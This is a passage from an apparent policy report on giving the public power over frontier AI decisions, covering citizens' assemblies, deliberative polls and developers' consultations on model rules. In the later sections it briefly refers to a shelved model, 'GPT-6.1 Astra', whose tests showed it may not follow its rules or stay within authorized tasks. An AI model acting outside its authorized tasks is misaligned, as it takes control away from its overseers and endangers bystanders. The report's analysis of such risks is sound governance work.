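The political scientist James Fishkin developed a related method, the deliberative poll, to measure what people would think if they had time to consider an issue. A random sample fills in a questionnaire, spends a few days discussing balanced briefing materials and questioning experts, and then fills in the questionnaire again. Participants do not have to agree on recommendations, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.

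Participants' opinions can change a lot during deliberation. In the late 1990s, Texas power companies held a series of deliberative polls with their customers. On average, the share willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. At America in One Room, a 2019 event with 523 registered voters, support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply for legal residence fell from 79 to 40 percent. Support among Democrats for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 to 21 percent.

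The closest parallel to a veto over an AI release comes from South Korea. In 2017, the new president, Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned against nuclear power, suspended work on two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. His government promised to accept the verdict of a citizens' panel on whether to finish them. The organizers surveyed about 20,000 people and invited 500 of those willing to take part, and 471 completed the process. They studied the question for about a month. At the start, 37 percent wanted to finish the reactors, 28 percent wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. By the end, 59.5 percent wanted to finish them. The government resumed construction, although Moon had wanted to stop it.

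The panel therefore had decision power in practice and did not use it to reject a frightening technology. However, 53 percent of its members wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. The money already spent on the reactors may have influenced them, though Austrian voters had rejected a finished plant.

However, a change of opinion does not prove better judgment, since people also change their minds after one-sided briefings. For Astra, organizers could run three separate panels with different moderators and witnesses. If all three reached the same verdict, it would be much less likely that one persuasive witness had decided the matter. If they disagreed, the developer and the public would know to give little weight to any single verdict. Three panels would cost very little compared with the $4 billion that the developer in the worked example earns from a release.

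### What became of the recommendations in Ireland and France

Ireland is the most famous success. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 combined 66 citizens chosen by lot with 33 politicians. It recommended legalizing same-sex marriage, which 62 percent of voters approved in a 2015 referendum. A later assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution almost completely prohibited. Sixty-four percent of its members supported allowing abortion for any reason, most of them with a time limit. In May 2018, 66 percent of voters voted to repeal the ban.

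Other Irish recommendations did worse. The government promised a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16, then dropped the idea. The convention had also recommended letting younger people run for president, but 73 percent of voters rejected that on the same day they approved same-sex marriage. Another assembly proposed new wording on care in the constitution. The government put a weaker version to voters in March 2024, and 74 percent rejected it.

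The Irish assemblies may have caused less change than people often claim. Public support for same-sex marriage and legal abortion had been growing for years, and a government that convenes an assembly may already be looking for a way to act. But the assemblies showed politicians that ordinary people could discuss abortion calmly and support a broader reform than many of them had expected. Any change to the constitution also needed approval in a referendum, so voters made the final decision.

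France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had no such final vote. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people looked for fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. They made 149 proposals, and Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends.

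Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. The environmental news site Reporterre counted about a tenth of the proposals as adopted unchanged. The government gave a much higher figure because it included partial adoption. When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10.

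Macron was free to interpret his promise, much as Anthropic was later free to drop its promise to pause. South Korea's government kept its promise, but it had given its panel one clear choice about two reactors. France had 149 proposals to consider, which made it easy to accept many of them in part and hard for outsiders to tell whether Macron had broken his promise.

Most assemblies make only recommendations. In Brussels, 45 citizens and 15 members of the regional parliament regularly draft proposals together, but elected politicians decide whether to adopt them. According to Internazionale, most supporters of such assemblies prefer this because they want to give citizens more say without dismantling the political system.

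Wilkinson's *When a Lottery Beat the Legislature* describes a New Hampshire forum where 56 residents spent three days on housing and produced six proposals, each with at least 70 percent support. He attributes the agreement to the lottery, since no participant had to win a primary or please a donor. The state legislature had argued over housing for years, but the residents did not have to find money in a budget or pass a law. A panel of 12 legislators will decide which proposals become bills in January 2027.

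### What everyone else thinks of the verdict

In *Scaling Up?*, Micha Germann, Sofie Marien and Lala Muradova report a survey experiment on how people outside an assembly see its decisions. On average, respondents considered a decision more legitimate when citizens chosen by lot had taken part than when politicians had decided alone. This suggests that an assembly could make a decision seem more legitimate even to people who had no role in it.

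In an online experiment by Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere, 3,102 Belgians read about a political decision. Compared with when politicians had decided without a citizens' panel, political support was higher when the government fully adopted a panel's recommendations and lower when it did not adopt them. If people react to companies in the same way, OpenAI would have a reason to follow a panel's advice on Astra, but it could avoid the risk of losing support more simply by not asking for advice.

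Both experiments measured what people believed about a decision. The philosopher Cristina Lafont asks whether an assembly has the right to make one, and argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that letting an assembly decide would require everyone else to defer blindly.

Suppose that 60 percent of the public opposes Astra's release. A panel starts with the same split, but after a month 60 percent of its members are in favor. Some members changed their minds because they learned things the rest of the public did not, so when the panel votes, its members no longer think like the public they are supposed to represent. A woman outside the panel who opposes the release has no particular reason to assume that she would have changed her mind too. She did not choose the members, she cannot vote them out, and they have not persuaded her. Lafont would rather have assemblies challenge governments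 and start public debates, so that other citizens can make up their own minds.

Hélène Landemore replies that people already defer to elected parliaments, though few follow the debates. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that deference need not be blind if an assembly works in public and gives its reasons, and if citizens can force a referendum on its decisions. She also thinks the public would first have to approve such a system, for example by voting for it.

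This is a good defense of an assembly that voters set up and can overrule, but it does not support a panel set up by OpenAI, which the public has not approved and cannot correct. Landemore's more recent book, *Politics Without Politicians*, proposes replacing elected politicians with rotating groups of citizens. *Can We Save Democracy?*, a critical review in The Nation, accepts that this would take power away from politicians but says the plan would rescue democracy "by wringing the democracy out of it".

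Oregon uses panels in a way that avoids Lafont's objection, because they give voters reasons that voters are free to ignore. About two dozen citizens chosen by lot study a measure on the ballot and write a page about it for the official voters' guide. In a 2010 survey about a measure for longer prison sentences, researchers showed this page to some respondents. About 40 percent of those who read it supported the measure, compared with roughly two-thirds of those who did not. The measure still passed, probably in part because many voters never read the page.

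### An equal chance of having power

Lotteries give everyone the same chance of being invited to an assembly, but not of serving on it, because some people can't accept and balancing the panel gives volunteers from rare groups better odds than others. Supporters often say that lotteries treat people as equals because everyone has the same chance of being selected. Even if that were so, people would not have equal power, since only those selected would have any through the assembly.

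Suppose a country drew one adult at random every year to decide alone which AI models companies could release. Everyone would have the same chance of being chosen, but one person would have all the power that year. An assembly of 100 is better because its members have to persuade each other, and a single reckless person cannot do much damage. Still, people outside the assembly have no say in its decisions. If the United States drew 100 new members every two years, an adult's chance of serving at some point in 60 years would be about 1 in 90,000.

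How much this matters depends on why equality is valuable. Kolodny objects to lasting hierarchy, but assembly members go home when they have finished and live with the decision like anyone else. On his account, their power therefore seems much less objectionable than that of OpenAI's leaders. Christiano's standard is harder to meet, because a dialysis patient who is never invited could reasonably complain that nobody has considered her judgment.

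Lotteries prevent a permanent elite from taking control, but on their own they don't give most people any control. To have control, the public would also need some power over the assembly, such as the right to choose its questions, overrule it in a referendum or abolish it.

### People who are already organized

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think the debate about AI and democracy has focused too much on assemblies. Farrell's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* draws on *The Concept of Representation* by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. Pitkin compared one kind of representative body to a map, which is good if it accurately reproduces a country's main features. Farrell points out that a map only provides information. Nobody authorized the members of a random panel to act for them, and the panel usually disbands before anyone can hold it accountable. A president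 or an AI company can ignore its conclusions if they are inconvenient.

Farrell and Han would pay more attention to parties, social movements and associations, where people with a common interest stay together for years. Members of such groups learn to bargain with opponents because they expect to face them again. One of Farrell and Han's examples is the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate about its algorithm at first, but patients and donors' families demanded a say. Reaching a compromise took a decade. Hardly anyone got everything they wanted, but most of those involved could accept the result.

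The dialysis patient would probably do better with a patients' association than with a panel chosen by lot. A panel of 100 Americans has only an 18 percent chance of including anyone like her, whereas the association could represent her at every release. It could also notice when OpenAI broke an agreement and take the company to court, long after a panel had disbanded.

But organized groups are often a poor guide to what the public wants. AI companies are organized too, and have far more money than patients. Some widely shared interests are also hard to organize. Nearly everyone would lose from a global catastrophe, but each person has little reason to pay dues to an association that works to prevent one, because she would benefit from its work anyway. A panel chosen by lot can represent such interests without anyone having to organize them. The panel could therefore set the risk limit after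 hearing from witnesses chosen by patients' groups, unions and companies, and the same groups could later monitor whether the developer complied.

### Assemblies on AI so far

Several assemblies have discussed AI, but none is publicly known to have had power over the release of a frontier model. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 citizens chosen by lot to advise on the European Union's approach to AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports on a later panel of about 150 people from all 27 member states. AI was one of many topics, along with social media, media literacy and crisis preparedness. The panel gave the European Commission 23 advisory recommendations, which the Commission said would inform its work on protecting democracy.

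Companies have also run forums, which *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) describes as promising but insufficient while they remain voluntary. The organizers of the first Global Assembly, in 2021, drew 100 locations at random, weighted by population, and recruited a member near each one to discuss climate change. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hoped that a permanent successor, which also began with climate, could later turn to AI. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make such deliberation part of international negotiations, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next UN dialogue on governing AI.

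### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore (2023), with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, proposed a global assembly on AI. Landemore and Tang (2026) returned to the idea in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* on September 23, 2026, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and Altman agreed. They propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments, and say it should help determine how fast developers go.

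Independence would mean that neither OpenAI nor the White House could write the question. In an earlier plan, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore suggests the United Nations as the natural convener of a global assembly. The assembly would come at the end of three stages. First, AI systems would ask as many people as possible what they want from the technology and what it should never do, and the answers could produce a draft within months. Then people would discuss the draft with each other online. Finally, national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would pass their conclusions to the global assembly, which could approve, change or replace the earlier text.

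Governments run the United Nations, though, so they would probably have some influence over the question. "Pace" also needs a definition before anyone can vote on it. It could mean the number of months between releases, the amount of computing power in a training run or the safety evidence a developer must produce before continuing. A company could comply with a limit on releases and still develop much more powerful models in private.

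Landemore expects the result of the three stages to bind governments as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and countries that ignored it would damage their reputations. She admits that many countries violate the declaration every day. The verdict would therefore be well-publicized advisory input. It might gain authority over decades, which is very slow compared with the pace of the AI development it is supposed to control.

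Landemore and Tang explain why rivals might slow down mainly by comparing the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory model in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two governments, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Each government should slow down if it is more than 75 percent sure that the other will. Each therefore needs reassurance about the other's plans, but not a world authority to force it to slow down.

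The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to reassure it that all of them will slow down. If it is 95 percent sure that each of four rivals will slow down, and they decide independently, it can be about 81 percent sure that all four will. With nine rivals, that falls to 63 percent, which is too low to reassure the developer.

Landemore and Tang want outside evaluators to check whether each company keeps to the agreed pace. They argue that evaluators who work for a company and judge it by its own risk limits cannot reassure a rival. A shared standard would help, and people might trust one from an assembly with both Chinese and American members more than one from either government. But in an assembly of 1,000 that reflected the world's population, about 170 members would be Chinese and 40 American, and American politicians would surely point out the imbalance. Many people would also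 doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely.

The argument depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If racing ahead while the other side slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, each government will race even if it is certain that its rival will not. Reassurance is then useless, and an agreement needs penalties. Landemore suggests excluding countries that refuse to participate from joint safety research and from favorable arrangements for buying chips. Those threats might work on a country that depends on foreign chips, but they would be much less effective against the United States, which has most of the leading developers and controls much of the chip supply.

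A global assembly could still be useful before governments agree on penalties, although it would not give the public power to stop a release. If it proposed a specific limit that people in many countries supported, negotiators would have a definite proposal to discuss, and politicians who wanted a slowdown could show voters that it was not just a rival's idea.

### A council that chooses constitutions for AI

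Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council, the body of 100 randomly selected Americans mentioned earlier, is less ambitious but would have some force. Every two years, the council would select three constitutions (documents that set out a model's values). A developer would have to train its model according to one of the three to win a federal contract that required it.

The council would choose among existing constitutions rather than write its own. These could come from AI companies, nonprofit and university research groups, or members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. Members would begin with three months of training. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, would help prepare the training material, test how models behave under each constitution and check submissions for serious gaps. It could also reconvene the council if new capabilities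 made a constitution inadequate.

Collecting signatures is an important option because it lets outsiders add a text to the list that no company would have offered. But assembly members would depend on CAISI for much of their evidence, and CAISI answers to the administration. The voting rules could matter as much. Suppose 55 members prefer cautious constitutions and 45 prefer permissive ones. If each member has three votes, the majority can select all three winners. A proportional system would give the minority about one of the three, and developers could then choose that permissive constitution.

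The council's choice would bind the government as a buyer, but not the developers. Frazier says developers could decline federal contracts or offer other customers models with different constitutions. He expects few to decline, because the contracts are lucrative and large companies might also prefer models that meet the federal standard.

A developer would comply as long as the contracts were worth more than the cost of complying. If the contracts brought in $500 million in profit and a new constitution cost $100 million in training and lost sales, the developer would adopt it. If the council could also demand that the developer give up the $4 billion release in the worked example, the contracts would be far too small an incentive. Procurement is therefore a reasonable way to influence how a model behaves but a weak way to stop a company from releasing it.

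A constitution also covers only some of the risk. It can require a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but it does not determine how well the developer tests and secures the model or whether the remaining danger is acceptable. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that a developer also cannot assume a model will follow its rules. A council with power over safety trade-offs would have to approve the evidence needed for a release as well as the values in the constitution. A law would have to apply the council's decision to companies that sell nothing to the government.

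## What developers' own consultations have decided

Frazier's council would choose the constitutions that developers use to train their models. Developers have already asked members of the public to help shape such documents, usually about 1,000 people at a time. These consultations have changed a few rules about how chatbots answer their users. As far as is publicly known, developers have not used them to ask whether to release a model, when to pause or how much risk to accept.

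### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly by having a model judge which of two answers better follows a written principle. Until 2023, Anthropic's employees had chosen all the principles. That year, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The nonprofit explains in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that it liked this training method because written principles can steer a model directly.

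Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how participants used Polis, an online platform that identifies groups of people who vote alike, to vote on existing rules or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers admitted only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because others had submitted off-topic statements in a pilot. The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements down to 275, removing, for example, a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records.

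Anthropic merged similar statements, reworded them for training and kept only those with broad support in both of the opinion groups that Polis had found. This last rule would be a serious problem in a consultation about safety trade-offs. It excluded a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about them. If the programmer and the dialysis patient belonged to opposing groups, the rule would probably exclude a statement about how much danger a useful model may pose, and the developer would decide the matter itself.

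Anthropic trained one small research model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less stereotype bias in all nine categories tested, especially disability, perhaps because that constitution put more emphasis on accessibility. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues later published the method in a conference paper, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

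Anthropic had not promised to use the result in its products. According to Ovadya and colleagues, it used one of the public's clauses, about respecting the rights of disabled people, to train a model that it released. The consultation therefore had some influence on Claude, but Anthropic chose which clause to use.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit parent offered ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, with at least 500 participants per team. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) suggested questions such as when a chatbot should give medical advice or emotional support, and which kinds of content developers should restrict. Teams could also write their own questions, but only about how models behave. OpenAI set this limit because it could test such rules by changing a model and comparing the results.

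The same announcement called for "strong public oversight" of decisions about deploying the most powerful systems. But OpenAI did not intend the experiments to be binding, "at least for now", and considered the answers less important than progress on the methods.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications and summarized the findings of the ten teams it funded in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Many teams found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A team called Collective Dialogues developed guidelines with American participants, and more than 72 percent of Democrats, of independents and of Republicans supported each one, even on vaccine information. Yet every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions,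 and they strongly disagreed with the majority's choices.

OpenAI then set up a team to bring public input into the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that a pilot with around 1,000 people had informed some changes. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller study, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI selected prompts on contested subjects. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

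A language model also ranked the answers, following the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. But OpenAI had previously trained the model on human preference data, and acknowledges that this may have influenced the rankings. The agreement may therefore be partly due to that training and not to the Model Spec reflecting participants' views.

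Researchers and another language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's staff adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. One change concerned political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also thought it was least likely to change its platform-level rules, which neither users nor businesses building on its models can override. Those rules include strict limits on dangerous content, so the public had the least influence over the rules that matter most for other people's safety.

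OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the participants. The participants had judged individual answers and had not considered, for example, whether a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a massive scale. But OpenAI had designed the study and could have shown them evidence about manipulation and let them discuss it, as the organizers of a citizens' assembly would.

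In January 2026, OpenAI released more data from the same participants in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The dataset contains about 15,000 criteria, many written by participants, for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. For a question about universal basic income, people wanted the model to give arguments on both sides and cite real trials. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scores can be used to measure how far a model departs from what these people want, but OpenAI did not promise to close the gap. Hitzig and colleagues point out that a high score can conflict with safety.

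### Meta's forums and board

Meta has run its Community Forums as deliberative polls with James Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford. In 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should advise people and how human the chatbots should seem. The participants could deliberate before answering, unlike those in OpenAI's 2025 study. But Meta was free to ignore their conclusions. Ovadya and colleagues describe the forums as informing Meta's policies and product decisions.

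Meta has given real power to a different body, its Oversight Board, which is made up of outside experts and does not represent the public. The board makes binding decisions about whether individual posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, but its advice on general policy does not bind Meta. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized the company for acting hastily but could not reverse the policy. An AI developer could similarly let a panel rule on disputed chatbot answers while its executives kept sole control over which models to release.

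### No vote on acceptable risk

Some questions about a model's behavior do involve safety. If a chatbot refuses more requests for help with computer security, criminals may find it less useful, but so will people who protect hospitals' computers. The grant program's question about restricted content could have led to a discussion of this trade-off. But asking whether a chatbot should answer a request is different from asking what chance of a major cyberattack would make the model too dangerous to release.

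Developers have barely defined their risk tolerances, so it would be hard to consult the public about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

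Stelling and colleagues explain that a company without a stated risk tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders have trouble examining it. If a panel told OpenAI that it would accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of a catastrophe, and OpenAI's policy prohibited only "unacceptable" risks, nobody could tell whether the company had followed the panel's advice. The companies also often left unclear who could veto a decision. These scores are for written commitments, so a company may have consulted people without mentioning it in its policy. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026.

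By one reasonable test, developers have asked the public about the wrong decisions. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for giving up power is strongest when a decision burdens outsiders who cannot easily opt out, and when its effects are large enough to justify the effort of a democratic process. One of their examples is choosing the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. Bystanders such as the dialysis patient cannot opt out of the effects of that choice, whereas users can often avoid a chatbot's political tone.

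OpenAI's original reason for asking only about behavior is still partly convincing, because a company can compare two versions of a chatbot but cannot both release a model and hold it back to see which works better. But the grant teams had about 14 weeks to build their tools, recruit participants and report their results, so a developer that planned a release a few months ahead would have had time to ask the public about it.

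Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are creating a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing before release and reporting of incidents. They modeled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin considers the plan undemocratic because no government agency would oversee the new body, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA.

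### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues devised a scale for how much decision power an organization has given to a democratic process. They borrowed the idea from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, which describe how much control has passed from the driver to the machine. The six levels are:

- **L0:** The company decides alone.
- **L1:** The company asks for recommendations when it wants them, chooses the question and interprets the answer.
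- **L2:** Participants produce a rule that is ready to use. It takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under criteria or a procedure set in advance.
- **L3:** The company has to carry out the participants' decision, as long as it is feasible and within their remit.
- **L4:** A binding process starts automatically under set conditions, such as before every release.
- **L5:** Democratic bodies also control when and how the company uses these processes.

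Moving from L1 to L2 mainly changes what happens if OpenAI's staff take no action. An L1 proposal would have no effect, whereas an L2 rule would take effect unless OpenAI vetoed it. Outsiders could then check whether OpenAI had followed its own criteria in using the veto.

Ovadya and colleagues placed Anthropic's and Meta's exercises on the scale. This report applies their definitions to place release decisions and OpenAI's exercises.

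| Exercise or decision | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Between L0 and L1 | It informed Anthropic's research and one clause in a released model |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | L0 | The teams tested methods, and no decision at OpenAI depended on the answers |
| OpenAI's Model Spec study, 2025 | L1 | The answers led to some changes, but staff chose which |
| OpenAI's CoVal, 2026 | L0 | OpenAI published people's criteria without committing to a change |
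| Meta's Community Forums | L1 | They inform Meta's policies and products |
| Meta's Oversight Board on posts | L4 | It regularly makes binding decisions |
| Meta's Oversight Board on policy | L1 | It gives only advice |
| Releases, pauses and risk thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI | L0 | The companies' leaders decide |

A higher level is not always an improvement. The Oversight Board reaches L4 without representing the public, and a company could hold a binding vote on its chatbot's tone while deciding every release alone. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separately assess the quality of a process, including whether participants are representative, informed and able to deliberate. They warn that giving more power to a poor process can bind a company to a bad decision. OpenAI's 2025 study would have been poorly suited to L3 because its participants ranked answers without discussing them or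 weighing one principle against another.

### Whether consultation buys legitimacy

Critics have long suspected that consultation makes powerful organizations look democratic while letting them keep all their power. In 1969, the American planning expert Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on a ladder and classed consultation as tokenism. She argued that people in power could claim to have considered everyone's views while deciding who benefits.

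Some of the arguments for company consultations support this suspicion. OpenAI writes that a key goal of collective alignment is to increase the legitimacy of its rules, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* says such work helps "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That overstates what an L1 process can do, since OpenAI's staff can reject anything the public proposes. Rose recommends public consultation partly to help companies and governments regain lost legitimacy. Ovadya and colleagues tell companies that democratic processes would cost much less than complying with regulation after the fact, being broken up under antitrust law or losing the public's trust.

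If a company can get these advantages at L1, it has little commercial reason to move to L2. It might also gain acceptance for decisions it never asked the public about. A user who hears that 1,000 people helped write ChatGPT's rules might assume that the public had also been consulted about the cyber risk from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI would then seem a more legitimate judge of that risk without having any more right to impose it.

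Amba Kak, a co-director of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, has made a similar charge about the companies' policy proposals. Mint's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* quotes her as saying that companies can no longer oppose every regulation, so they are putting themselves "in the driver's seat". A company could use consultations for the same purpose by citing them to argue that a law was unnecessary, though Kak was not talking about consultations.

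The organizers' candor is evidence that the exercises are more than publicity, since companies that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to draw attention to problems. OpenAI told grant applicants to guard against sham participation and later conceded that a largely automated process might not confer enough legitimacy. Anthropic published its doubtful choices, including a probable mistake in the prompts it used for training. Still, far more people probably heard that the public had helped write the rules than read about the flaws.

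Supporters can also cite better decisions. Anthropic's research model became less biased, which is good evidence that outsiders notice things a company's staff miss, and the disability clause went into a real product. But Anthropic probably sacrificed very little by accepting that clause. None of the consultations is known to have made a company delay a product or give up significant revenue, which following advice about a safety trade-off would often require.

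Another defense is that developers and the public need practice first. Ovadya and colleagues write that organizations have to build "democratic muscle" and that taking on too much at once can backfire. The grants produced tools that others can use, along with useful warnings about changing opinions and unrepresentative samples. But ranking chatbot answers teaches people little about judging a risk estimate when safety tests are inconclusive. To prepare for public decisions on releases, a company would need to practice on questions more like those a release raises.

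Advice can also be a first step toward binding commitments, as OpenAI suggested in 2023 when it described public input as non-binding "at least for now". More than three years later, OpenAI has not given a public process binding power even over its chatbots' behavior. It may be too soon to judge, since Ovadya and colleagues published their scale only in 2025 and the methods are still improving. But nothing so far suggests that consultation leads to binding power by itself.

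Even a binding promise may have little effect if the company sets the conditions. In 2009, Facebook, now part of Meta, promised to obey user votes on changes to its governing documents if at least 30 percent of active users took part. In December 2012, it held a vote on whether to abolish the voting system. About 88 percent of some 670,000 voters wanted to keep the system, but Facebook had around a billion users, so roughly 300 million would have had to vote for the result to be binding. Facebook treated the result as advice and abolished the system.

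### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could compare how often a company adopts easy and difficult proposals. Suppose participants make 20 equally popular proposals, ten that would barely affect the business and ten that would delay a launch or lose customers. If the company adopts eight of the easy proposals and seven of the difficult ones, the advice has real influence. If it adopts eight easy ones and no difficult ones, participants have mostly given it permission to do what it was already willing to do. For this comparison, the company would have to publish every proposal with its reasons for accepting or refusing it, and someone independent would have to estimate each proposal's effect on the business.

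Part of this work could begin now because OpenAI has released the data from its 2025 study. An independent team could derive proposals from the participants' rankings and explanations and compare them with the changes OpenAI considered. Popular proposals missing from OpenAI's list would suggest that the company filtered them out before the official review, though honest differences in interpretation could also explain their absence.

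Researchers could also investigate whether consultations replace regulation. OpenAI described its grants as complementing government regulation. Its lobbying records and testimony could be searched for cases where it cited public input as a reason to weaken or delay a law. Such cases would support the critics. If a company instead argued for giving public bodies legal power over its releases, it would be much harder to accuse of consulting the public merely to appear legitimate.

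A promise with a fixed date would test more directly whether advising a company leads to power over its decisions. Ovadya and colleagues note that a company can make a process binding for a limited time, such as two years. OpenAI could announce that a panel's rules on, say, emotional support would take effect by default from a certain date. If that worked, it could do the same for a safety standard. If a company kept postponing the first step after the methods had proved reliable, critics would have strong evidence that advice does not lead to power.

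Before trying again to release the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could ask a panel what evidence would convince it that the model stays within its authorized tasks. The company could also publish in advance the only grounds on which it could refuse the panel's standard. This would be an L2 process about a real safety trade-off. If the standard delayed the launch, OpenAI's response would be better evidence of its intentions than another survey about chatbot answers.

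## Elected governments, urgent decisions and rival developers

No developer is known to have asked the public how much risk a model like GPT-6 Astra should be allowed to pose, but the public can still limit that risk by electing legislatures, which can pass laws that developers must obey. If those institutions work, new forms of public participation in AI may be unnecessary.

### Five objections to more participation

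Johannes Himmelreich opposes the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections:

- AI does not create the kind of power that calls for democratic justification.
- New forms of participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions.
- Participation uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
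- Participation is morally shortsighted, so it leads the public to overlook some problems and creates others.
- Participation is the wrong response to the injustices that people hope it will fix.

The objection about power is based on the premise that people can demand a democratic justification for a system that coerces them, pervades their lives or organizes their cooperation. Himmelreich thinks software does none of these things unless it is part of something larger, such as a tax system. But people who want control over Astra object mainly to OpenAI's decision to release it. That decision puts nearly everyone who depends on a computer in some danger, so its effects seem pervasive enough to need a democratic justification even if they aren't coercive.

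The cost of participation is a good reason not to consult the public about every chatbot setting. It is a weaker reason not to consult them about flagship models, which each developer releases only a few times a year. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in cities, recommends matching the effort put into participation to the risk and weighing its cost against the harm a deployment could cause.

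Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that the public can overlook serious harms. But elected governments made that decision, so leaving AI to elected governments would not avoid the problem. Himmelreich reasonably doubts that participation would correct an injustice such as a hiring algorithm that discriminates against a minority, because a majority might vote to keep it. However, the case for public power over catastrophic risk does not depend on participation curing discrimination.

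In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks but argue that eight common objections to it are misconceptions.

The charge of duplication is harder to answer. *Power to the People?* (2022), which otherwise favors participation, agrees that activities run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics. A panel set up by OpenAI would therefore be a poor substitute for a law. Himmelreich would have democratic institutions decide broad questions, such as performance standards, and leave detailed ones, such as the choice of training data, to experts and companies.

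Merel Noorman and Tsjalling Swierstra doubt that anyone can separate the two so neatly. They stress, as Wielinga and Buijsman note, that AI is part of political systems. For example, a remote off switch in a smart electricity meter lets a company sell prepaid electricity but could also let hackers cut off a whole neighborhood, so whether to include one is not only an engineering question. Similarly, when ChatGPT flags a risky action by Astra, it may ask the user to review the action instead of stopping, which affects how much danger other people face.

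Noorman and Swierstra also argue that AI changes the institutions meant to control it. Governments increasingly rely on AI companies' products, for example, and an agency that could not do its work without Claude might hesitate to restrict Anthropic. Elected governments still have some control over the industry, but it may weaken as the industry grows.

### Who sets the limit in current law

In some industries, public authorities set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

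Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are skill levels that trigger additional safeguards. Astra's Critical rating therefore indicates how well the model can break into computers, but not how likely it is to close a hospital. Current laws give developers wide freedom to decide how much of that danger is acceptable.

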